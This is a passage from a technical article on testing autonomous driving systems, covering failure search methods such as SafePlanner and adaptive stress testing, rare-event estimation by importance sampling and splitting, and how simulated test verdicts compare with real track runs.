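| Type of failure | Causes | Hazardous behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, or getting stuck while passing an obstacle | 4 | 113 |
| Getting stuck in a lane or at a junction, or failing to turn | 6 | 244 |
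| Failing to stop or pull over in an emergency | 4 | 157 |
| Failing to reach the destination for other reasons | 1 | 6 |

At most 113 of the 520 were therefore collisions. Many of the others came from small faults in the planner's rules. In one, the planner allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 metres apart. On the test map they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car stayed in its lane, missed its turn and stopped without telling the driver why. In another, a virtual wall held the car at a stop sign, and the planner could remove the wall only while it recognised the stop sign scene. When the car replanned its route just after its front had crossed the line, the planner no longer recognised the scene, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again.

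Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, which accounted for 186 of the 520 behaviours. The targeted failures disappeared, and later tests showed no apparent side effects, although the paper doesn't report how extensive those tests were. Fixing most of the other 11 causes would have required adding missing functions or changing the path optimisation, which could have broken scenarios that already worked.

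SafePlanner's tests ran 83.63% of the relevant functions in the planner and exercised 63.22% of its decision outcomes. These percentages exclude code that needs a different configuration or scenarios outside the study's scope. Kim and colleagues could test only 30 of the 80 possible scene transitions, partly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary details, and no test had more than one other vehicle. In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and random testing found four.

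Reading the code helped because Apollo's developers had written its scene logic as explicit rules. A trained network usually runs the same code whatever the scene, so code coverage reveals little about its behavior. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed practitioners, and none reported using this kind of white-box testing on end-to-end systems.

### Adaptive stress testing

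A scenario with ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ versions. Adaptive stress testing makes such a search manageable by choosing the disturbances one step at a time and learning which choices lead towards a failure. Lee and colleagues developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search receives this reward:

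- R_E, a fixed non-negative reward, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s.

The logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one path to a collision needs a single event with probability 1/1,000, and another needs five events with probability 1/10 each. Their log-probabilities are −6.9 and −11.5, so the search ranks the single-event path higher. R_E has to be large enough compared with −d that finding a failure takes priority over maximizing probability.

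Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow disturbances that earlier runs have tried. Prefer those with a high average reward, but add a bonus for those with few tries.
2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Choose the remaining disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. Add up the reward and update the average for every choice along the path.

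The search does not require access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled copy of ACAS X, so they searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator. This also let them replay any failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In another, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. They called this combination operationally very unlikely, but their traffic model gave it a probability density about 12 times that of the altitude crossing. A search for the most likely failure can therefore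 mislead if the probability model is poor. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the search could not find any failure that starts with a sensor error.

A variant of the method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs both systems with the same random seeds and rewards cases in which the first fails and the second stays far from failure. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, and a developer could use it to look for failures that a new version of a planner introduces.

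### Generating scenarios with learned models

Other methods start from a network that has learned how traffic moves, so that the vehicles behave realistically before the search makes the scene dangerous. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published in November, edit such scenes using temporal-logic rules. For a scene in which the vehicle ahead brakes, the procedure is:

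1. Take a five-second scene without a collision, either from a generative network or from recorded traffic with a planned path for the car under test.
2. Find the smallest change to the vehicle ahead that makes it brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that the car would hit it if the car did not react.
3. Keep that vehicle's movement fixed and find a safe response for the car. The response may begin only 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes visible.
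4. Accept the scenario if both movements satisfy all the rules.

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners on 100 valid edited scenarios from each of two datasets, and on the unedited versions of the same scenarios. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or left the road.

| Planner and data | Unedited scenes | Edited scenes | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
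| Diffusion Planner, nuScenes | 0% | 6% | 5 |
| Flow Planner, nuScenes | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| Diffusion Planner, CommonRoad | 3% | 13% | 10 |
| Flow Planner, CommonRoad | 4% | 18% | 15 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Almost all the additional failures were collisions with the vehicle whose movement the method had changed, so those changes probably caused them.

Language models can write the rules from a description such as "a vehicle turns across the car's path", and a program checks each draft and returns errors for correction. The planner tests used rules written by the researchers. In a separate experiment, drafts from six language models led to valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote optimisation code instead. Across all the experiments with drafted rules, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash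 types that the data could represent. Language models can therefore save some work in writing scenarios, although most attempts fail.

### Could the car have avoided the crash?

Many generated crashes are not evidence of a fault in the system, because no driver could have avoided them. In one test type of the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, a bicycle crosses the road at 36 km/h when the car is only a short distance away. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) criticise the benchmark for lowering a system's score after such a crash without checking whether the system could have prevented it.

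Their own method, critical-configuration testing, creates difficult situations in which a safe action always exists. Suppose the car is a distance xₑ from a crossing of length c and travelling at speed vₑ. Another vehicle with right of way is a distance xₐ away and approaching at the speed limit v_max, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road at a distance x_f beyond the crossing. The car can wait safely if its braking distance B(vₑ) is at most xₑ. It can safely go first if

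v_max × T ≤ xₐ and B(V) ≤ x_f,

where T is the time it needs to clear the crossing and V is its speed when it does. The tests use distances close to these limits. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods with practitioners, the participants considered this approach highly valuable, because differences between systems are clearest near the limits of what is safe.

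Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) and found safety problems in all of them, including collisions and traffic violations. In one test, InterFuser was stopped at a yield sign and needed the other vehicle to be at least 24 metres away to cross first. When that vehicle was 5 to 20 metres away, InterFuser could have waited, but it pulled out in almost every run in which it had room beyond the crossing, and both vehicles were in the crossing at once.

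The result also depended on chance. In a merging test near the limit, five runs of the same scenario produced four different verdicts, from waiting safely to a collision, because CARLA can generate different sensor data for the same situation. The systems' top speeds were only 14 to 23 km/h, so the tests may have missed faults that appear at higher speeds. Li and colleagues also used each system's own measured braking distance, which gives a system that brakes weakly more room. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a system brakes as hard as a car should.

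After generating a scenario, Zeng and colleagues check whether the car could avoid a collision. In all 284 valid scenarios of their main comparison, the car could keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the danger became visible and then avoid a collision by braking in its lane. It never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s², which is fairly gentle.

A safe action may exist in theory even if no reasonable driver would find it in time. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the system with a model of the "careful and competent" driver in UN Regulation 157, and attributes a collision to the system if the model driver would have avoided it. Its scenario generator, CARS, trains one of the surrounding vehicles to cause such collisions. The main driver model would have avoided 88.7%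 of the collisions CARS produced, about twice the share for the best competing generator, although only CARS was trained towards this goal.

The results also depend on the driver model. Two other models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the collisions. All three models would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. On German roundabouts, the share of collisions avoided by the main model fell to 57.5%, partly because the models respond by braking, which is less effective when vehicles approach from the side. Steering may still have prevented a collision that the model driver could not avoid. Unavoidable crashes can also be useful for testing whether the car slows before impact, which Uber's car in Tempe barely did.

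Avoidable scenarios can still be implausible. Xiao and colleagues found physically infeasible movements in only 0.04% of their main results, but a physically possible movement may still almost never happen. Zeng and colleagues found that, on nuScenes, the accelerations of their edited vehicles differed from recorded driving about twice as much as those of the unedited generated traffic. They accept this because an attack is not typical driving. A rare movement is enough to show that a failure exists if a real driver could make it. But a search can just as easily find a fault in the simulator as one in the planner.

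### What an empty search and a failure count mean

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 encounters. They note that the search may have missed one, or that none may have been possible from that starting position. If runs are drawn at random and none fails, the rule for event-free miles still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. A directed search gives no such bound, because each run depends on earlier ones and the search may have made thousands of runs in a harmless region.

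A search that finds no failures is more convincing if it can find faults that engineers inserted on purpose, as Proma and colleagues did with their drone. Even then, the result is evidence only about similar faults and the disturbances that the search could choose. SafePlanner could not have found a collision with a pedestrian, because it only ever added one vehicle.

The share of failures in a searched set isn't a failure rate either. SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, or 2.5%, but its algorithm kept returning to the scenarios that scored worst. Zeng and colleagues could raise the share without changing the planner, by adjusting a single constant that set how hard the car would need to brake. With the higher setting, Flow Planner failed in 42% of the nuScenes scenes with a braking vehicle ahead, compared with 13% of the original versions of those scenes.

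Searching for failures can bias comparisons between planners. If engineers find scenarios in which version A fails and then run them on version B, B will probably look better because nobody has searched for its failures. A fair comparison needs a separate search for each version, or scenarios chosen independently of both.

Suppose a planner fails in every cut-in with a gap of less than 5 metres and never otherwise, and 1 in 10,000 cut-ins on real roads has a gap that small. If a search spends half its runs on these cut-ins, the planner will fail in 50% of tests, although its failure rate in real cut-ins is 0.01%. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if they know how often each scenario appears in the search relative to real traffic.

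## Estimating how often the system will fail

With that correction, engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests that are much harder than real driving. They use these harder tests because simulating ordinary traffic and counting the failures takes too many runs when failures are rare.

### Counting failures directly

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, engineers draw N scenarios with the same probabilities as in real traffic, simulate each one, and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is μ, they can expect Nμ failures, with a standard deviation of about √(Nμ). Dividing the second number by the first gives

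relative error ≈ √(Nμ) / (Nμ) = 1 / √(Nμ).

Precision therefore depends only on how many failures the simulation finds. A hundred failures give an error of about 10%, and 10,000 give 1%. If the planner fails once in a million runs, collecting 10,000 failures takes 10¹⁰ runs, or about 317 years of computing at one second per run. A company can spread the work over thousands of computers, but it would have to repeat the runs after every change to the software.

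### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the tests, and fail(x) equal 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

μ = Σ p(x) fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x).

The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each failure counting as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate from N runs is therefore

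μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a short gap, and the planner fails in 2% of these and never in the others. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers run 10,000 tests and give half of them a short gap.

| Class | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight of a failure | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
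| Short gap | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Other | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.2 by 10,000 gives the correct failure rate, 0.00002 per run, with an error of about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 5 million runs to reach the same precision, and 10,000 plain runs would have an 82% chance of finding no failures.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. If the planner also fails in one in 50,000 ordinary cut-ins, the true rate doubles to 4 × 10⁻⁵. There is a 90% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary tests fails, in which case the engineers would still report about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent error of 10%. If one ordinary test did fail, it would count as much as 1,000 short-gap failures and raise the estimate to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many experiments, but most of them give an estimate that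 is too low.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. Engineers in structural reliability call it subset simulation, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called splitting. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly dangerous events and the last one is the failure, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

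Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give an overall probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 18 million runs to match that error.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied splitting to a car that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle and then merges back. The only random element was a perception error model. Their procedure uses robustness to decide which runs to continue:

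1. Run N simulations and calculate the robustness of each.
2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous runs fall below, and discard the safer ones.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, up to the moment when the survivor first fell below the threshold. Simulate the rest again with new random errors.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches the level that counts as a failure.
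5. Multiply the shares of runs that survived each stage by the share of final runs that failed.

The method produced better estimates than plain Monte Carlo and importance sampling, with fewer simulations. Its estimates also converge on the true probability as N grows, which adaptive forms of importance sampling don't guarantee. But with a limited number of runs, it works best if failures develop gradually. The early stages may discard runs in which a detector could later have suddenly lost a pedestrian during an otherwise safe approach.

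### A braking test with very different answers

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows how inaccurate importance sampling can be. It simulates a car in CARLA that follows another vehicle for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. Both start at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the vehicle ahead then brakes abruptly. The car makes an emergency stop if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A run counts as a crash if the distance from the car's windscreen camera to the other vehicle falls below 2 metres.

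The detector was YOLO-V3, a neural network trained on KITTI, a public collection of real traffic images. CARLA's images look too different from KITTI's to test the detector fairly, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced it with a perception error model. They fitted a small network to the detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles. The network takes an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion, and predicts the chance that YOLO-V3 detects it.

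The adaptive sampler changes the chance of detection according to the distance between the vehicles. It learns in ten stages of 100 runs each. After each stage, the program ranks the runs by robustness and adjusts the sampler to make the most dangerous ones more likely, especially those that are probable under the original error model. The weights can differ so much that a few runs would dominate the learning, so the program raises each weight to the power 0.1 when adjusting the sampler. It then calculates the estimate from a final 100 runs, using their full weights.

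For comparison, a naive sampler detected the vehicle with a flat 50% chance in every frame. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | 0 | 0 | – |
| Naive sampler, 100 runs | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive sampler, 1,000 runs | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampler, 100 final runs | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

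The naive sampler found more crashes per run than the adaptive one, but its first estimate was about 10³³ times lower. It simulated a missed detection of the vehicle in half of all frames, including those where a miss was harmless. At safe distances the real detection rate was between 98% and 99.9%, so each needless miss made a run roughly 50 to 1,000 times less probable. The adaptive sampler kept detection close to normal at safe distances and lowered it only when a miss could cause a crash. Its crashes were typically about 10⁶⁹ times more probable under the error model than the naive sampler's.

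Finding many failures therefore doesn't show that an estimate is good, and neither does a small standard error. The naive sampler's first result had a standard error of only 18%, because all ten repetitions had missed the same probable crashes. Using ten times as many runs raised the estimate about 18,000-fold, which was a better warning that the first result was unreliable.

The adaptive result is more credible but still has a wide margin of error, ranging from 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ depending on how the program measured robustness. It is also better evidence against a much lower failure probability than against a higher one. An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the true value, but there is no similar limit on its chance of falling far below the true value.

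Innes and Ramamoorthy had no true value to compare with, because finding one by plain Monte Carlo would have taken too many runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) were able to make such a comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which tested an estimator for rare outputs of AI models. They compared its estimates with independent reference probabilities for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

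Even a perfect sampler would have estimated only the probability of a crash within the model. Innes and Ramamoorthy multiply the miss probabilities of successive frames, which assumes that misses are independent given the scene. If misses persist from frame to frame, crashes are far more likely than estimated. They acknowledge that their error model also leaves out weather, time of day and false detections. The estimated probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so almost any omitted cause, such as low sun or a brake fault, would be more likely than the crashes they counted.

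### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

The same idea can work in a whole street of simulated traffic. In a 2023 study in Nature, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test with dangerous manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning improves a network's choices by rewarding useful results, but almost all moments in ordinary traffic contain no information about crashes. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, removes those moments from the training data and keeps the dangerous ones, such as a driver running a red light.

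Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in test miles and a 1,000-fold reduction in testing time and cost. The team also tried the method with a real car on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a motorway track in Ypsilanti. The surrounding vehicles and their drivers' behaviour were simulated, so the car could encounter a red-light runner without risk to anyone.

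Liu's group has since built an open-source simulator, described in *TeraSim* (2025), and a test procedure for outside assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with simulated drivers who behave like recorded ones. At every time step, each driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust these chances until the crashes among simulated drivers match real crash statistics.

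The program then makes dangerous moments more frequent. For each vehicle near the car under test, it considers every possible manoeuvre and multiplies two probabilities:

danger of a manoeuvre = P(a human driver would do it) × P(it leads to a crash).

It adds these up for each vehicle, selects the one with the highest total, and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles drive normally. To weight a whole lap, it divides the natural probability of what the vehicles did at each time step by the probability of the same behaviour in the test, then multiplies these ratios together.

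*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. In the simulated town, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Over about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Autoware's estimated rate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, or one every 332 miles.

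The tests also uncovered specific faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then stayed stuck. Its developers fixed this error after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive on.

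Autoware is clearly much worse than a human driver in this simulator, but the factor of about 1,000 is less certain. Human crash records probably leave out many light contacts, while the simulated count includes impacts with a speed difference below 5 mph. The experiment is also an easy test of the method. At one crash every 332 miles, plain Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error after about 33,000 simulated miles. It would need about 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver, and engineers most need an accurate shortcut for cars that safe.

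Liu and colleagues repeated some laps with a real Lincoln MKZ and virtual traffic at the Ann Arbor track. They saw several crashes, consistent with the simulation, but ran too few laps to estimate a separate crash rate. In both settings they gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate doesn't account for perception errors.

### Collision rates from recorded drives

A company with a large fleet can start from its own recordings. Engineers replay each recorded scene with the new software in control, count the collisions and divide by the simulated distance. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of this process at Zoox, a robotaxi developer. Zoox simulated 800,000 recorded scenarios, equivalent to about 50,000 miles, and found 1,300 collisions.

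That is one collision every 38 miles. The statistical error is only about 3%, but this is the rate in simulation, and the rate on the road may be very different. Farid and colleagues say that some collisions in their data are false, for instance because the car departs from the recorded drive, but they consider many of the others a real concern. They want to see whether a software change raises or lowers the simulated rate. False collisions matter less for this comparison if they affect both versions equally. But cautious planners have more false collisions in log replay, so the effect won't be equal if the new version is more cautious.

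Simulating enough miles to show that violations are rare is expensive. In an example by Farid and colleagues, a developer wants to show that a violation occurs no more than once in 50,000 miles, and simulates ten times that distance. At 35 mph this takes about 14,300 hours for one service area, or roughly $23,000 at the cloud price they quote. Their estimate of about $93,000 per code change corresponds to four such areas.

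A network trained on 14 million ten-second recordings sorts similar scenarios into groups. A second network, trained on past simulation results, predicts how likely each scenario is to end in a collision. To save simulation runs, the program samples difficult groups more often, but it takes some scenarios from every group. If it runs 500 of a group's 10,000 scenarios and finds four collisions, it multiplies the four by 20, which works like an importance weight, and estimates 80 collisions for the group.

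Choosing only the scenarios predicted to be hardest found more collisions for the same number of runs, but it left 8% of the groups untested and gave no clear way to calculate a total rate. The safer method still assumes that the sampled scenarios represent their group, which is doubtful if a group of 10,000 contains a few collisions with one unusual cause.

### When the estimate is wrong

Every simulated failure rate depends on how often the traffic model produces each situation. In the cut-in example, if the model produces short gaps in one cut-in per 1,000 but real traffic produces them in three, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. The error can go either way, and more runs don't reduce it. Matching crash statistics, as Liu and colleagues do, is a useful check, but a total can match because two errors cancel out. Their model represents human error as overlooking another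 vehicle, while the crash research they cite attributes only 41% of cases to failures of recognition and another 33% to bad decisions. The model's drivers are also based on recordings of human traffic. If an automated car stops where people don't expect it to, they may react in ways that are rare in those recordings.

If the sampler never reaches one of the ways the system can fail, the estimate is too low, and the results may not show it. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that standard checks can miss even a large underestimate. The Michigan method is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a model of human driving to predict which manoeuvres will lead to a crash. It therefore gives little or no extra testing to manoeuvres that a human driver would handle easily but that confuse the planner.

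Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability instead. They train a network to draw a boundary that contains all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. A poor network makes the bound looser but still valid. The guarantee requires that making a disturbance larger never turns a failure into a pass, which is often untrue in driving. For example, a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the lane before the car arrives.

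The simulator also has to be accurate in the last second or two before a crash, where importance sampling concentrates its runs and engineers have the least real data. The estimated failure rate will be too high if the simulator produces crashes that wouldn't happen on the road, and too low if it misses crashes that would. Engineers can correct simulated averages with a smaller set of real drives, as *Sim2Val* (2025) does, but real drives contain very few crashes. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. They judged that large-scale virtual driving was not ready for use because it lacked essential validation.

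Finally, a collision rate does not measure how often people are injured or killed. Liu and colleagues sort crashes into four levels by the difference in speed at impact, so a 12 mph collision with a van falls in the same level as one with a pedestrian. A count that ignores severity can make the worse version of a planner look safer, if that version avoids many light bumps but causes a few more fatal crashes.

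ISO 21448 links dangerous behaviour to harm through a chain of probabilities, which Betschinske and colleagues write as

rate of harm = rate of the behaviour × P(others are exposed) × P(they can't avoid it) × P(serious injury).

Suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in 10% of these cases, its driver fails to stop in 20% of those, and 1% of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. If the car is allowed to cause one serious injury in 100 million km, it may brake needlessly once every 20,000 km. If 3% of the collisions actually cause a serious injury, it may do so only once every 60,000 km, and a car that brakes needlessly every 20,000 km causes three times the permitted number of serious injuries. Betschinske and colleagues note that these probabilities can depend on the system. For instance, a new version that brakes more gently would need new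 figures for how often the driver behind fails to stop and how badly people are hurt.

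## Checking simulation against real driving

Simulated test results are only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenarios with a real vehicle and comparing the outcomes. Some difference, called the reality gap, always remains. For testing, it matters most when it changes whether the system passes or fails.

### Two kinds of disagreement

False confidence, a pass in simulation where the real car would fail, can let a dangerous fault reach the road. A false alarm, the opposite error, costs engineers time, and they may make the planner worse by trying to fix a fault that isn't there. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their October 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap, call for benchmarks that report all four combinations of verdicts:

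| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car fails in simulation** | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| **Car passes in simulation** | False confidence | Confirmed pass |

A high overall agreement rate can hide missed failures. If the real car fails in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, a simulator in which it never fails agrees with reality 98% of the time and misses every failure. *SimFusion* (2026) compared two simulators with each other and found the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for a planner called FrenetiX. But the car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios, and most disagreements involved dangerous situations.

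Engineers therefore need separate rates for false alarms and missed failures. When they find a failure in simulation, they need to know how often such failures would not occur in real driving. Before a release, the more relevant rate is the share of simulated passes that would be failures on the road.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports all four numbers for one scenario class. In it, a car running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road for one to three seconds and then walks on. The team built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario. In about 2% of them, the car broke the safety rule, which required more than 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and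 the pedestrian.

The team then chose seven of these tests for the real track: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two clear passes. They did 23 runs in total with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Such experiments stay small because they are laborious. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
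|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 | 3 |
| **Safe in simulation** | 1 | 14 |

Simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 runs based on simulated passes was unsafe.

The share of real failures that the simulation missed is much harder to estimate. It missed one of the six in the table, but simulated failures make up 35% of the track runs and only 2% of the simulated tests. If the table's rates held for all 1,294 tests, about 16 simulated failures and 85 simulated passes would be unsafe in reality, and the simulation would have missed 84% of the dangerous cases. The true share is probably lower, because the one missed failure came from a test close to the boundary, and the team deliberately picked several such tests. All five runs of the clear passes were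 safe, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

A stricter rule in simulation would reduce false confidence but cause more false alarms. The test behind the missed failure had passed in simulation with 3.35 metres to spare. A rule strict enough to reject it would also have rejected three other tests that were safe in every track run, and false alarms would have risen from 3 to 15.

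Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. One of the simulated failures was unsafe in two track runs and safe in two others. In another test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The team had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator.

To separate this variation from the reality gap, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the dummy's actual timing from the track. They compared the drives with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two movements and counts one metre or one second of deviation as 1. The simulated drives differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. If the deviation were small enough, a simulated pass could guarantee a real one. For example, if the real distance can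 never be more than 1 metre shorter than the simulated one, a simulated pass with 1.5 metres to spare must also be a real pass. But none of the seven tests had more than 3.45 metres to spare, so deviations of 5 or more rule out such a guarantee.

### From a discrepancy to a changed verdict

Many differences between a simulator and reality do not affect the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a difference may change the car's behaviour, and the changed behaviour may change the result. Researchers need evidence for each link.

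If a simulated detector picks up a pedestrian a tenth of a second sooner than the real one does, a simulated car travelling at 30 mph stops 1.3 metres earlier than the real car. The test result is the same if the simulated car stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian, because the real car still stops 3.7 metres short. But if the simulated car stops only 1 metre short, the real car hits the pedestrian. Differences in traffic behaviour can also change the result. If simulated drivers always make room, the planner may merge into a gap that a real driver would close.

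In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced parts of a simulation with real ones. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and tested an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor. Besides full simulation and full reality, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car drove but its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

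| System and track | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real sensor data, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy obstacles | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
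| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The car failed in 7 of the 29 real runs and 5 of the 29 fully simulated ones, but no simulated failure corresponds to a real one. The full verdict table would show no confirmed failures, five false alarms, seven cases of false confidence and 17 confirmed passes.

Comparing success rates alone can be misleading. In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone performed nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality. The paper reports no significant difference in success rates and calls the two environments statistically equivalent. But a comparison of nine pairs could easily miss a real difference, and similar rates don't show that the same flights would fail in both environments. Retesting only the faults found in simulation can reveal false alarms, but not cases that pass in simulation but fail in reality. *Uncovering Failures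 in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of six faults that had appeared in simulations of small drones. Four also occurred in real flight, and the other two came from differences between the simulator and reality.

For the modular model car, the researchers traced the false confidence to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car passed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further than the real car, and its left turns were 45% too tight. These motion errors barely affected the test results when the planner had the true obstacle positions, probably because the controller corrects the car's course as it drives.

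Unrealistic images probably caused both kinds of error in the end-to-end system. The network had learned from real camera images recorded in the first room. The simulated images looked so different that it drove off the track, even when it was steering the real car. In the second room, the unfamiliar surroundings disrupted the network's driving in reality but not in simulation, where the images were plainer.

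Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as real driving in every row of the table. This method still needs a real car and a track, so engineers can't use it for thousands of tests. The experiment was small, and its simulator was not photorealistic. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though perhaps larger or smaller ones.

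### What researchers usually measure

Few studies trace the reality gap through to its effect on test verdicts. Of the 235 peer-reviewed studies in the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, for example with more realistic images or traffic. Improving on an earlier simulator doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable, and a better camera model won't help if unrealistic traffic causes the wrong verdicts.

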